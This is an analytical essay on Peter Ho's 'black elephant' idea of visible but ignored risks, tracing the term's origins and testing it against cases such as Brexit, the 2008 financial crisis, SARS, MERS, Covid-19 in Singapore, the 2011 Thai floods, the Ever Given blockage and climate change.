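# Peter Ho on "black elephants": visible risks that governments ignore

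## What a black elephant is, and where the phrase came from

A black elephant is a serious risk that people can see coming but nobody deals with, and that is then treated as an unforeseeable shock when it strikes. The term combines two older phrases, "black swan", a momentous event that almost nobody could have predicted, and "the elephant in the room", a problem that everyone can see but nobody mentions. Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, has used the term in speeches since at least 2016 to explain why governments fail to prepare for dangers they know about.

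Ho led Singapore's civil service from 2005 to 2010 and held senior posts in the defence and foreign ministries, according to *Challenges of Governance in a Complex World* (2017) by Teo, then the country's deputy prime minister. In 2009 Ho founded the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), a small unit that studies long-term questions for the whole government. The CSF has been part of the Prime Minister's Office since July 2015, according to its *Foresight 2017* (2017), and Ho still advises it.

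### The parts of the idea

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a statistician and risk analyst, gave the term "black swan" its current meaning. Europeans assumed that all swans were white until they came across black ones in Australia. *Governance at the Leading Edge* (2008), an article in ETHOS, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, describes three traits of a black swan event. Nothing in past experience points to it, its impact is extreme, and people invent explanations afterwards that make it look predictable.

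Ho usually cites Taleb alongside Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who in 2002 divided knowledge into "known knowns" (things we know we know), "known unknowns" (gaps we are aware of) and "unknown unknowns" (gaps we do not suspect). A black swan is an unknown unknown. Ho (2016) argued in *Society at Risk*, a speech given that December, that most disruptions are not black swans. Scientists can predict storms and eruptions with growing accuracy, and analysts can put probabilities on many other shocks. Governments ought to take precautions against these risks but often do not.

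Ho called the black elephant "a cross between a black swan and the elephant in the room". It is a problem that everyone can see but no one wants to deal with, "and so they pretend it is not there". When it finally blows up, "we all feign surprise and shock", as if it had been a black swan.

Ho never presented this as a checklist, but in effect a risk is a black elephant if it was visible, those able to act on it did not, and they professed surprise afterwards. Preparing for a visible danger is ordinary risk management, and a danger that nobody could see is a black swan. In the same speech, Ho described SARS in 2003 as a black swan for Singapore and MERS in 2015 as "more of a black elephant" for South Korea, which had years of warning.

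Michele Wucker's "gray rhino" is a similar idea. The CFA Institute, which interviewed Wucker, describes it as a highly likely yet ignored threat. Ho's definition doesn't specify how likely the threat is, and it adds that people claim afterwards that nobody could have known.

Ho doesn't say how likely a black elephant is. Others who use the term do, and they disagree. Word Spy, a website that collects new words, defines it as an "unlikely but significant risk", while the *Black Elephant* entry on the futures website Postnormal Times has "extremely likely and widely predicted events". Ho is probably wise to leave the odds out, because a government can be at fault for being unprepared for something with a one-in-three chance of happening.

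### Who coined it

Word Spy's earliest citation for "black elephant" dates from 2009. In it, a writer complains that a government will not admit to some problem because that would force hard choices before an election, and credits Lloyd Davis with coining the phrase for such events. One contemporary's word is thin evidence, but nobody has a better claim than Davis. Several accounts nonetheless attribute the phrase to Ho. Teo said at the launch of Ho's book in December 2017 that Ho had adapted the two older expressions "to come up with" the black elephant.

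Vinay Gupta defined the term in the same year. In the passage that Postnormal Times quotes, he described an event that experts widely predict, and said that people "attempt to pass it off as a Black Swan when it finally happens". His examples were the economic crisis and pandemic flu. He also noted that the experts who gave the warning go from the margins to celebrity once they turn out to be right, a point that Ho's definition leaves out.

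Five years later the phrase reached many more readers through a column by Thomas Friedman (2014). Friedman had heard it at a parks congress in Sydney from Adam Sweidan, a London investor and environmentalist, who explained it as a cross between a black swan and the elephant in the room. Sweidan spoke of a herd of environmental black elephants, including deforestation and ocean acidification, and said, "When they hit, we'll claim they were black swans." Ho's wording in the 2016 speech is so close to this that Ho may well have taken it from the column, or from someone who had read it, but Ho credited nobody. By then the definition was in general circulation anyway. Michael Mainelli, who chairs the London firm Z/Yen, gave almost the same one to GARP, a risk managers' association, and remarked that "I and others have used the term".

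Ho's earliest known use of the phrase is in a speech from December 2016, when he introduced the black elephant as "a new member of my menagerie". He may have used it before then, though the word "new" makes a much earlier use unlikely. In January 2016 he discussed black swans, Rumsfeld and strategic surprise in an article on planning in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, but did not mention black elephants.

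Ho had made the argument behind the phrase several years earlier, in *Thinking About the Future* (2010), published in ETHOS. Ho wrote that governments could anticipate many of their surprises but often took no precautions, and blamed bias and poor incentives. Ho later borrowed the phrase that Davis, Gupta and Sweidan had used to name the pattern, and added this proposed explanation of why officials fall into it, along with cases from public administration and a set of remedies.

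Ho also had an audience that could use the idea. In April 2017 he gave a public lecture, "Hunting Black Swans & Taming Black Elephants", to 490 officials, academics and students, according to Yong's (2017) Straits Times report of the same name. That October, the public service's magazine, Challenge, published *Future Beasts And Where to Find Them*, a glossary of foresight animals that quoted Ho's definition and added two corporate examples, the declines of Kodak and BlackBerry. A 2024 volume of essays for Ho's 70th birthday is titled *Peter Ho's Menagerie*. Singapore's officials clearly learned the vocabulary, but none of these sources gives an example of a ministry changing a plan because of it.

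### Why people leave visible risks alone

Ho's explanation starts with perception. He borrows the term "creeping normality" from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* to describe how conditions can get slightly worse each year without alarming people, because they compare this year with last year and the difference is always small.

Governments that do notice a risk still have to weigh a future loss against a present expense. Ho points to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give future losses and gains too little weight against present ones. Economists often model how large a cost A feels when it is D years away as A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and a flood will do 100 units of damage in year ten unless the government pays 40 for a barrier in year eight. Today the damage feels like 100/11, or about 9, and the barrier like 40/9, or about 4, so ministers sincerely resolve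 to build it. In year eight the barrier costs the full 40, while the damage, still two years off, feels like 100/3, or about 33, so they postpone the barrier. Someone who discounted the future at a steady annual rate would never reverse course, because both figures would grow in proportion as the dates approached. Ho uses the term more loosely, for any undue neglect of the future, but the reversal helps explain why governments keep promising to deal with a problem later.

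Elections make this worse, because political leaders have little reason to worry about a problem that may not arrive until after they leave office. Ho described democratic governments as "often catatonic" about distant consequences. In 2010 he had listed other incentives against acting. Hedging against a risk costs money, and a single country cannot fully hedge against a risk that crosses borders. A planner who brings up a radical alternative may be seen as unrealistic, and so has reason to make the scenarios more palatable.

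Ho's 2016 account of terrorism in France combines several of these. Before the September 2001 attacks, he said, French security officials were already worried that the grandchildren of North African migrants were growing up alienated. The officials lacked the resources to deal with the problem, and nobody allocated them any because it "must have seemed like an abstraction". Ho then listed the attacks of 2015 and 2016 as the result. He gave no evidence that the attackers fitted the officials' description, so the causal claim is weak. The story is more useful for clarifying the second condition of the test. The officials who saw the danger did not control the money, so "those able to act" can only mean the politicians who did.

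The last step is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel at facts that clash with their beliefs or interests. In *Risk Communication in the Real World*, a speech at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk, Ho (2018) argued that an uncertain future threatens long-held mental models, and often business or self-interest, so people respond with denial. Organisations then underestimate the risk, ignore the warning signs and act decisively only once the crisis is under way. Ho called this "the mother lode of black elephants". He also said that bias can make people overestimate a risk. After the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that an extra 1,600 of them died on the roads within a year.

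This explanation partly conflicts with the definition. A person can only *pretend* that a problem is absent, or *feign* surprise, if they know about the problem. Someone affected by creeping normality hasn't noticed it, so their surprise is real. Of Ho's four mechanisms, electoral incentives fit the definition most easily, because a minister can understand a risk and still leave it to a successor. Cognitive dissonance is an intermediate case, in which a person half-knows about the risk. The difference matters in practice because better information might help an official who has failed to notice a trend, but it will do little for a politician who has noticed and would rather wait.

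Ignoring a risk is a mistake only if somebody could have done something useful about it at an affordable cost. Ho conceded in 2010, for example, that an asteroid could destroy the earth and that Singapore could not sensibly prepare for it, given the cost.

### Brexit

Ho's best-known example is the June 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. In the April 2017 lecture, which Yong's newspaper excerpted, he said that the UK Treasury had made no contingency plans for a Leave vote, although the polls showed a close race, and that the armed forces had "reportedly" done nothing either. Only the Bank of England had a Plan B, he said, and the government "looked decidedly flat-footed the day after the referendum".

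The risk was visible. The date was fixed, the ballot offered two options, and the polls put them close together. According to Challenge, Taleb said of another close contest, the 2016 US presidential election, that a "50-50" event cannot be a black swan.

Parliament's inquiry broadly supports Ho's claim that the government failed to act. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee reported in July 2016 that ministers had made a considered decision not to instruct key departments, including the Foreign Office, to plan for a Leave vote. It called that decision gross negligence. The finding supports the charge that departments across government were unprepared, but it does not settle what the Treasury itself had done.

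The committee's finding also complicates Ho's diagnosis. He called the black elephant "the evil spawn of our cognitive biases" and offered a psychological reason for the Bank's better showing. He surmised that its governor, Mark Carney, could be dispassionate because he was "Canadian-Irish" and had "no emotional skin in the game". A simpler explanation is that financial stability is part of a central bank's job, and markets were bound to move after a Leave vote whatever the governor's nationality. Ministers, meanwhile, were campaigning for Remain, and a leaked plan for leaving would have embarrassed them. Their considered decision not to plan looks more like political calculation than cognitive bias. It still fits Ho's wider account, as an example of electoral incentives.

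Professed surprise is the hardest condition to establish for Brexit. Calling the government flat-footed means only that it was unprepared, which repeats the charge of inaction. Ho quoted no minister claiming that the result had been unforeseeable, and the claim would have been hard to make with polls that close. Brexit is a clear case of a government that saw a risk and chose not to prepare, but it does not meet the full definition of a black elephant. Ho himself asked, "Surely this is an example of a black elephant?"

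### The 2008 financial crisis

The financial crisis raises a different difficulty, which is deciding what counts as a visible risk. Ho began the section of his 2018 speech headed "The Black Elephant" by saying that central bankers before 2008 believed they had mastered the economy so well that deep recessions were no longer possible, and that "those who foresaw an impending crisis were roundly ignored". In *Navigating Complexity Through Imagination*, a November 2025 speech published by the Centre for Strategic Futures, he used the same crisis to illustrate emergence, the way a complex system produces outcomes that nobody can work out from its parts. He said the crisis arose from housing policies, financial instruments, regulation and risk models interacting "in ways that few anticipated".

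Both statements can be true, because a person can see that lenders are taking reckless risks and expect a crash without knowing which institutions will fail or how the losses will spread. A regulator who expects some kind of trouble can make banks hold more capital, but breaking the particular chain of events that leads to collapse requires detail that, on Ho's later account, hardly anyone had.

The greater difficulty is that Ho's definition requires a problem to be visible to everyone, yet in 2010 he wrote that most experts had dismissed the danger and that only "the few", such as the economist Nouriel Roubini and Taleb, had seen it coming. If that is right, the crisis does not meet his definition. It fits better with Gupta's version, which requires only predictions from experts, or with the gloss in Challenge, where the threat is obvious "to everyone (or the experts who give warnings)",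 though even then "the experts" has to mean a minority of them.

A minority's warning is an awkward standard for visibility, because some economist forecasts a crash in most years, and in hindsight people pick out the ones who were right. The same glossary includes the "red swan", a probable and much-feared event that never arrives, such as the Y2K computer bug. Before the fact, it can be hard to tell a good warning from a red swan. Ho himself warned in 2010 of "retrospective coherence", the way the present always makes sense once it has happened, although events could have gone many other ways. To show that the crisis was visible in his sense, he would need evidence that officials in 2006 had grounds to believe Roubini over the many who disagreed.

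His own account of who gave the warnings offers some evidence of that kind. He noted that Roubini did not live on bank bonuses, which made it easier to contemplate a crash. He later made the same argument about Carney, but it is stronger here because bonuses gave bankers a direct reason to keep lending. An official at the time who asked which forecasters stood to lose by being pessimistic would have had a reason to discount the majority's confidence.

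Claims of surprise are easier to find for the financial crisis than in the British case. Wucker told the CFA Institute that the black swan became popular in 2007 partly because it offered "a very convenient explanation for the financial crisis". But not everyone who used the term was making excuses. The 2008 ETHOS article had listed the sub-prime mortgage crisis, with a "perhaps", among Singapore's black swans and wild cards. That may have been a fair description for an official in Singapore, far from the American mortgage market, but it was much less fair for a regulator in Washington.

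## Disease outbreaks from SARS to Covid-19

Disease outbreaks recur, so a government that suffers one can prepare for the next. In his December 2016 speech, Ho described SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) as a black swan for Singapore, but he thought MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), caused by a related virus, was more of a black elephant for South Korea. He argued that by 2015 health authorities had learned from SARS and already knew about MERS.

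### SARS, MERS and Ebola

SARS reached Singapore on 25 February 2003 with three women who had stayed at the same Hong Kong hotel as an infected doctor from Guangzhou. It spread quickly through the hospitals, and at first the medical authorities did not know how. Ho's figures, 238 people infected and 33 dead, match the Singapore Ministry of Health's *SARS Situation Update* (2003). According to the Singapore Medical Association, the case count rose from 206 to 238 when officials began to include people who tested positive but had normal chest X-rays, which lowered the fatality rate from 16% to just under 14%.

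South Korea had much more warning. Doctors had identified MERS in Saudi Arabia in 2012, and Ho said that its "high morbidity rate" of around 40% had put authorities everywhere on high alert. Morbidity means illness, but Ho evidently meant the share of patients who died. The Korea Times (2016) put that share at about 40% elsewhere and 20% in Korea. Ho's count of 186 infections and 36 deaths matches a July 2015 update from the World Health Organization (WHO), *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus* (2015). Oh (2018), a physician at Seoul National University, reports that 16,993 people were quarantined and 38 died, probably a higher count because some patients died after July.

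Korea had made some preparations for MERS: in 2014 its disease-control agency had prepared a test, published guidelines and trained health workers. The failures came in the hospitals, where, by Oh's count, five patients accounted for 83% of transmissions. Kim and Tandi (2016), in *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV) outbreak in South Korea, 2015*, blamed late diagnosis, failure to quarantine these "super spreaders", relatives who visited and nursed patients, and poor government communication. Chung (2016), in *MERS white paper published*, reported that the health ministry's own review, which surveyed 245 officials and 46 outside experts, also blamed weak leadership and lax quarantine. State auditors asked the ministry to discipline 16 officials, including the head of the disease-control agency.

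Korea had made plans but had not prepared its hospital wards well enough, so the charge that those able to act did nothing is too strong. Much of Ho's own criticism concerns what happened after the virus arrived. He noted that the agency closed its Twitter account to the public for a day in early June, when people were demanding to know which hospitals had cases. He did not show that any official claimed the outbreak had been unforeseeable. The evidence supports his wording, that MERS was "arguably" and "more of" a black elephant, but not a much stronger claim.

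Ho also called Ebola "arguably" a black elephant. A small outbreak in Guinea in 2013 became an international emergency in 2014 and, by his figures, killed over 10,000 people and cost West Africa billions of dollars. He thought that aggressive action at the start, including by WHO, could have stopped it. Korea neglected a danger it could see three years before its first case, whereas Ho's complaint about Ebola is that people hesitated once an outbreak had begun. Better hospital training might have helped in Korea, but hesitation calls for someone with the authority to declare an emergency while there are still few cases.

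### Who could have known, and when

Ho's label for SARS is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech, in which he listed pandemics among the disruptions that are mostly *not* black swans. One reply is that the label depends on who is looking and when. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) dates China's first probable case to 16 November 2002, more than three months before the virus reached Singapore. A doctor in Guangdong could have known about the outbreak before a health official in Singapore had any sign of it.

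That reply needs a limit, because otherwise an official could turn any danger into a black swan by refusing to look at it. It is fairer to judge the people responsible for a risk by what they could have found out with reasonable effort. Singapore's officials had a good excuse for not foreseeing the SARS virus because it was new to science, an excuse Korea's officials did not have with MERS.

A government could have foreseen an outbreak of some new respiratory disease and prepared for it, for example by building isolation wards, even though nobody could have foreseen the SARS virus itself. This distinction removes most of the contradiction in Ho's speech. The economist Frankel (2020) argued in *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Predictable* that well-informed analysts knew a pandemic was likely to happen eventually, but could not say that it would probably happen in any given year. Taleb, Bar-Yam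 and Cirillo (2020) similarly wrote in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that events can have "stable and well-known properties" and still be unpredictable.

### What worked against SARS, and what it cost

Ho gave much of the credit for Singapore's response to an early decision to treat SARS as a national crisis and not only a public health problem. That let the government draw on every agency. The army made a whole division available to the health authorities, the police did the same, and within weeks defence scientists had developed a contact-tracing system and an infrared scanner for fever. The drawback is that soldiers, police and scientists have to set aside other work. Ho also conceded that departments tend to put their own work first, so governments have to rehearse joint responses, which takes time in years without a crisis.

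The help was available because Singapore had spare capacity. Ho called the armed forces and the defence laboratories an "insurance premium", and doubted that the country could have coped without this "fat" in the system. He counted financial reserves as insurance too. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government drew on them for the first time, to help pay for a S$20.5 billion package that encouraged firms to retrain workers instead of laying them off. Governments have to fund spare capacity and reserves even in quiet years, when cutting them looks like good management.

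Spare capacity can also be in the wrong place. An army division can deliver meals and trace contacts, but it cannot replace intensive-care nurses. In the speech *Singapore's Covid-19 Response*, opposition member of parliament Giam (2023) argued that health care was stretched even before Covid-19, and described staff who worked long overtime and had no time for toilet breaks.

Ho also praised the government's openness. Every afternoon during SARS, WHO observers attended a conference where officials presented the past day's data, and saw the same raw figures as the health ministry. Political leaders admitted to the public what they did not know, and Ho believed that this kept fear in check because people already trusted the government. But early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the government published its outbreak alert level, which it had designed for use by ministries, and the news set off panic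 buying.

Ho thought that in a serious and uncertain crisis "it is often better to overshoot rather than undershoot". Singapore put contacts of SARS patients under home quarantine, some with electronic bracelets, and hired a security company to keep track of them. Foreign newspapers called the measures draconian, though Ho noted that other cities later copied many of them. The measures largely burdened people who were well. The health ministry described those in quarantine as healthy individuals who might have had contact with a patient.

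Taleb and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for overshooting. In their simple model, an outbreak that starts with X₀ cases and grows at a rate r reaches X₀eʳᵗ cases after time t. Suppose it starts with 100 cases and nobody intervenes for 60 days. At 5% growth a day it reaches about 2,000 cases, at 10% about 40,000, and at 15% about 810,000. An official who thinks 5% and 15% equally likely might plan for 10%, but the average of the two outcomes is about 406,000 cases, ten times the figure for 10%. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore makes early action more valuable, and waiting for better data can lead to far more cases.

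They also argue that deaths from pandemics have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are far more likely than on a bell curve. They estimate that the chance of a pandemic killing more than x people falls roughly as x⁻ᵅ, with α below 1. On that estimate, when a very large death toll doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls by less than half. The worst cases therefore dominate any average, and past averages are a poor guide to future pandemics.

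Parts of the model are exaggerated, because real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or cautious, and deaths cannot exceed the world's population. Taleb and colleagues also restrict their advice to risks that multiply and threaten whole systems, so it does not apply to every black elephant. Even for a contagious disease, their argument supports imposing restrictions early much more strongly than keeping them in place.

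### Covid-19

Governments had heard many warnings about a pandemic before 2020. George W. Bush spoke about the next pandemic at the US National Institutes of Health in 2005, and Barack Obama did so there in 2014. A week before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, his aides attended a briefing on an exercise about a fictional influenza outbreak.

Taleb was irritated to hear people call Covid-19 a black swan. Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020) reported that he told Bloomberg it was "a white swan" and that companies had no excuse for being unprepared. He had co-written a warning on 26 January 2020, when the outbreak was still small. In The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, he complained that governments "did not want to spend pennies in January" and would now have to spend trillions.

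The pandemic could still have been a black swan for most people, who had never heard the experts' warnings, but that does not excuse health ministries, whose job includes listening to such experts. Rojas (2020) pointed out in *Black and White Swans* that governments outside China also had a more specific warning in early 2020, because they could watch the outbreak in China before the virus spread worldwide.

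Covid-19 comes closer to Ho's full definition than Brexit does, because the danger was visible, many governments responded late, and people called it a black swan. Judging whether a particular government feigned surprise still requires checking what its ministers said.

Singapore is a harder case because it had prepared. In his 2025 speech, published by the Centre for Strategic Futures, Ho said that experience with SARS had helped the government declare a national crisis quickly. He also admitted that lockdowns, the effects of social isolation and the difficulty of managing information had gone beyond what the government had planned for. The pandemic as a whole was not a black elephant for Singapore, because officials had acted on the risk and were still genuinely surprised.

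Ho knew the details well from interviewing ministers and civil servants for an internal review. That review fed into the *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023), published by the Prime Minister's Office. The White Paper is therefore the government's assessment of itself, based partly on the work of a man whose own advice was being tested, but it is fairly frank about what went wrong.

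Singapore's preparations after SARS let it respond quickly when Covid-19 began. The government had set up a national public health laboratory and a centre for infectious diseases. The laboratory developed a test from the virus genome that China had released, and the centre handled a large share of the patients. A ministerial taskforce was in place on 22 January 2020, a day before the first confirmed case. By the end of 2022, Singapore had recorded 1,711 deaths among 2.2 million cases, a fatality rate below 0.1%, compared with about 1% worldwide.

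That comparison is weaker evidence for preparation than it seems, because countries that detect more mild cases have lower fatality rates, and most of Singapore's infections came after mass vaccination. Plans made after SARS had little to do with the vaccines. In 2020, officials surveyed more than 35 vaccine candidates and paid for the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines before their trials had finished.

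Money was the most flexible kind of spare capacity. The government spent S$72.3 billion over two financial years, S$36.9 billion of it from past reserves, and could direct it to needs that nobody had planned for. Physical stocks were less adaptable. The country had enough surgical masks for medical staff and for haze, but not for everyone to use daily. Testing capacity was also limited, and at first public hospital laboratories could run only about 1,000 Covid-19 tests a day.

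The plans suffered from what the Singapore Prime Minister's Office called the tendency to "fight the last war". SARS had been short and mostly confined to hospitals, so officials expected a pandemic to last a few months and kept most of their medical stockpiles in hospitals. They also assumed that supply chains, at least within the region, would keep working.

The worst consequences came in the dormitories that housed about 300,000 migrant workers. When the first case appeared there in February 2020, officials followed procedures from SARS, because the prevailing view was that people without symptoms could not spread the virus. Nearly half of the residents had caught it by the end of the year, though only two died. In *On the COVID White Paper*, another opposition speech in Parliament, Perera called the outbreak "a blight on the report card".

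The workers' dormitories were the closest thing to a black elephant in Singapore's pandemic, though Ho did not call them one. Crowded housing would obviously help a respiratory virus spread, yet the government did not know which block each worker lived in, because the dormitory operators held that information. Spread without symptoms did come as a surprise, however, and the government later acknowledged that its early precautions had been insufficient.

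The government found openness harder to sustain than it had during SARS. It first told healthy people that they did not need masks, partly because masks were scarce, and then made them compulsory in April 2020. It later admitted that its initial advice should have been less definitive. It also promised to use data from its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, only to trace contacts, but later disclosed that the police could use the data in criminal investigations. Both episodes damaged trust, but in a 2022 Pew survey, 88% of Singaporeans still said that their country had dealt with the pandemic well.

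The record on overshooting is mixed too. Officials concluded that they should have tightened the borders faster at the start, even at the risk of overreacting, which supports Ho's advice. But they also kept migrant workers under restrictions for longer than necessary, which harmed the workers' mental health. And when home recovery began in 2021, the health ministry had expected only 2 to 2.5% of patients to need hospital care, but cautious screening sent 30% to hospital, using up beds that the caution was supposed to protect.

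### Preparedness since the pandemic

The government said in 2023 that it would plan for a wider range of pandemics, including ones unlike SARS or Covid-19. It promised a separate team to think ahead during a crisis while other officials dealt with immediate problems, and set a target of being able to vaccinate everyone aged 50 or over within three to four weeks. It also called for a dedicated public health body, and the Communicable Diseases Agency opened in April 2025. These are sensible responses to the failures of 2020, but nothing on the scale of Covid-19 has tested them yet.

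International preparedness has been less steady. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but postponed negotiating the terms for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The United States, long one of WHO's largest funders, left the organisation in January 2026. Countries far from the first cases rely partly on WHO for early warning of an outbreak, although Singapore's health ministry first learned of the Wuhan cluster from media reports.

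## Floods, climate change and the Suez blockage

The Chao Phraya river in central Thailand often floods in the rainy season, and people on the plain have long adapted to it. In 2011 the water rose unusually high and stayed for months. More than 800 people died, and seven large industrial estates flooded. In his 2018 Cambridge speech, Ho called the disaster "arguably" a black elephant, because everyone knew the river flooded but insurers had never modelled the hazard.

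### The Thai floods of 2011

Ho put the economic cost at US$46 billion, a figure from the World Bank's *2011 Thailand Floods*. Manufacturers bore about 70% of it. Toyota, Canon and the hard-drive maker Western Digital lost production, and the price of hard drives roughly doubled worldwide. Japan's three big property insurers lost more on the Thai floods than on the Tohoku earthquake and tsunami seven months earlier.

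Much of Ho's account closely follows an analysis by the insurance market Lloyd's of London, which Insurance Journal (2012) summarised. In it Adityam Krovvidi, who ran catastrophe modelling in Asia for the broker Aon Benfield, said that the flooding "was not a 'Black Swan'" and that insurers "were simply fooled by historical experience". This admission of error counts against the last part of Ho's definition, because people in the industry were not pretending that nobody could have known. Their surprise at the time seems to have been real. During the floods, an interviewee told Insurance Journal (2011) that people had not expected so much wealth to be at risk in Thailand.

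Past experience was reassuring, because no industrial park had flooded in four decades. According to Guy Carpenter's *Thailand Flood 2011* (2012), a reinsurance broker's review, the basin had major floods in 1983, 1995, 1996 and 2006, including a roughly 1-in-50-year flood in 1995. The dykes around the parks held that year. In 2011 workers reportedly raised the dykes with sandbags, for fear that heavy machinery would damage the dykes, and the sandbags gave way.

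A flood-free record like this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a flood big enough to breach a park's defences has a 2% chance of happening in any year. A factory that operates there for 30 years then has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰) of being flooded. But there is also about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) that 40 years will pass without such a flood, so an insurer could easily see no floods in that time and conclude that the danger was negligible.

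Ho said that "a little more rain than the historical maximum" and man-made factors such as deforestation had caused the disaster. A modest increase in rain can cause a much larger increase in flooding. Guy Carpenter reports that at one observatory in the upper basin, a normal rainy season brings 1,192 mm of rain, of which about 842 mm evaporates and 350 mm runs off into the rivers. Evaporation hardly changes from year to year, so nearly all the extra rain becomes runoff. The 2011 season was 24% wetter than average, which on these figures would raise runoff by about 80%. The actual increase was larger, and the river at Nakhon Sawan carried more than twice its average volume. The operators of the two biggest dams had also released little water between March and July, which left less room in the reservoirs for water from later storms.

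The case against the Thai government is stronger than the case against the insurers. Nagashima's *FY2016 Ex-Post Evaluation of Technical Cooperation Project*, written for Japan's aid agency, notes that a Japanese study had prepared a flood master plan for the basin in the late 1990s. Yet the government's plan after the disaster, available from the Thailand Board of Investment, listed the lack of a long-term master plan among the country's problems, along with an outdated database and obsolete laws. Presumably the earlier plan never guided policy. If so, officials had both seen the hazard and received a proposal for dealing with it.

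### The hindsight objection

Ho conceded in 2018 that predicting how badly a Thai flood would disrupt supply chains around the world would have required "a big leap of imagination". This weakens his example, because the most expensive consequence of a visible hazard was hard to foresee. A person could expect a river to flood without expecting computer makers on other continents to run short of parts.

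Some people could foresee the effect of a Thai flood on hard drive production more easily than Ho suggests. In its annual report for the year to July 2011, Western Digital told investors that it made most of its high-volume hard drives at two plants in Thailand, and that a flood at any of its main facilities would cause a substantial loss of sales. But it listed floods with fires, earthquakes, tsunamis, political instability and power cuts, and did not mention the Chao Phraya river. Companies write such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a list that covers nearly every danger gives managers little reason to spend money on one over another.

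This raises the same hindsight objection as the financial crisis did. After a disaster, people pick out the warnings that came true and conclude that the danger was obvious. Ho recognises this effect. In McKinsey's *An interview with Peter Ho*, he recalled that Singapore built its first container terminal when most people would have advised against it. The decision now "looks perfectly logical", he said, but it "could have also gone badly wrong". If the terminal had failed, critics could have cited that advice and called the failure a black elephant.

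The best answer to the objection is a record from before the event showing that somebody considered the specific danger and dismissed it. Ho gave an example in his November 2025 speech, published by the Centre for Strategic Futures. He said that a 2007 review of safety guidelines for the Fukushima nuclear plant relied on a 1938 earthquake and dismissed a much larger one from 869 as "too historical", despite archaeological evidence. The 2011 tsunami closely matched the 869 event. If Ho's account is accurate, Fukushima is a better example of a black elephant than the Thai floods, because the reviewers had the relevant evidence and chose not to use it.

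### The Ever Given

On 23 March 2021 the Ever Given, a 400-metre container ship, ran aground in a single-lane stretch of the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. More than 400 ships queued at the two ends. Ho said in the 2025 speech that the effects spread through supply chains for months and worsened a semiconductor shortage. He called the incident a black elephant because everybody could see the danger and nobody had dealt with it.

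Specialists had seen the hazard. Wise, a journalist, reports that two other very large container ships had become stuck in the canal in the previous four months. The insurer Allianz Commercial recalled in *How do operators approach the salvage of such a huge ship?* that many in the salvage industry had warned that container ships were getting too big to rescue efficiently. Maritime security researchers wrote in The Conversation that they had spent the past month discussing a nearly identical scenario.

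The hindsight objection applies to the researchers' evidence, because they often simulate accidents, most of which never make the news. The two earlier groundings are better evidence because they involved the same kind of ship in the same canal. But neither became a global crisis, so they may have reassured the people in charge.

The consequences of the Suez blockage were easier to foresee than those of the floods in Thailand. According to *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook from the Centre for Strategic Futures, which Ho advises, the blockage stalled close to 12% of world trade. The handbook uses the accident to illustrate ripple effects that are "difficult to anticipate from precedent alone", which seems to conflict with Ho's claim that everyone could see the risk. Both descriptions are partly right, because anyone could see that closing such a busy canal would be expensive, even though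 nobody could have listed all the goods that would run short.

It is less clear that anybody ignored the risk. Egypt had widened part of the canal in 2015, although UNCTAD's *Event*, a case study by the UN's trade and development body, still lists its limited width as a factor, along with the ship's size, its full load and a sandstorm. Shipping companies had good commercial reasons to keep buying bigger ships, because a larger vessel carries each container more cheaply. The company keeps that saving, while other people bear much of the cost of a blocked canal. Cognitive bias may have played a part, but the incentives alone would explain why ships kept growing. Ho also did not show that anyone professed surprise, and the description of the incident he quoted, a "worst-case scenario that many saw coming", suggests the reverse.

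### Climate change

Ho treats climate change as the standard example of a danger that grows slowly in full view. GovInsider's *Revealed*, based on an interview with Ho around 2019, uses it to illustrate the black elephant, noting that oil companies cast doubt on the evidence while the biggest nations keep increasing their consumption. Several of Ho's explanations for inaction apply, because warming is gradual and the cost of cutting emissions comes long before most of the benefit. Thomas Hale, who wrote *Long Problems*, also stresses the delay, discussing in the Lowy Institute's *Climate change and the great procrastination* (2025) why governments struggle with issues whose consequences are so distant.

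Conflicting interests also make climate change harder to address. Ho calls it a "wicked problem", meaning that its stakeholders disagree about what the problem is and therefore about how to solve it. A carbon price may reduce emissions but hurt particular industries and households. Nuclear power provides steady low-carbon electricity but raises concerns about safety and waste.

The terms "black elephant" and "wicked problem" are hard to reconcile, because everyone can see a black elephant, while people facing a wicked problem cannot agree on what the problem is. Climate change can be both only if people disagree about something other than the danger itself. Two governments might agree that warming is harmful, for example, but dispute which of them should pay to stop it. If a company sincerely denies the evidence, however, it disagrees about the danger itself, and the problem is not visible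 to it in Ho's sense.

Governments have acknowledged the danger of climate change and taken some action, so "ignored" is too strong a word. Nearly all of them joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, and many have promised to reach net-zero emissions, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add. But they have done much less than their own targets require, which is still a serious failure. Global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2015, and according to the CSF's handbook, no country has yet achieved net zero.

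Climate change also doesn't "blow up" at a single moment, so officials have no one occasion to feign surprise. They are more likely to do so after a particular flood or heatwave, which they can call unprecedented even though scientists had predicted more events of that kind.

### Agreeing that a danger exists

Ho's remedies begin with public agreement. In the Cambridge speech he argued that big risks are not just a matter for actuaries, and called risk "a broader social construct". He meant that even when a hazard is real, a country has to agree that the risk exists before it will pay for flood barriers, contingency plans or insurance.

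Ho's main example is the Netherlands, where about a fifth of the land lies below sea level. The Dutch reclaimed much of it as polders, areas that stay dry only because of dykes and pumps. A failure in one place threatens the neighbours, and Ho said this taught people that their survival depended on one another. The Dutch have spent billions of dollars on flood defences since a catastrophic flood in 1953, and he doubted that any Dutchman thought the money was wasted.

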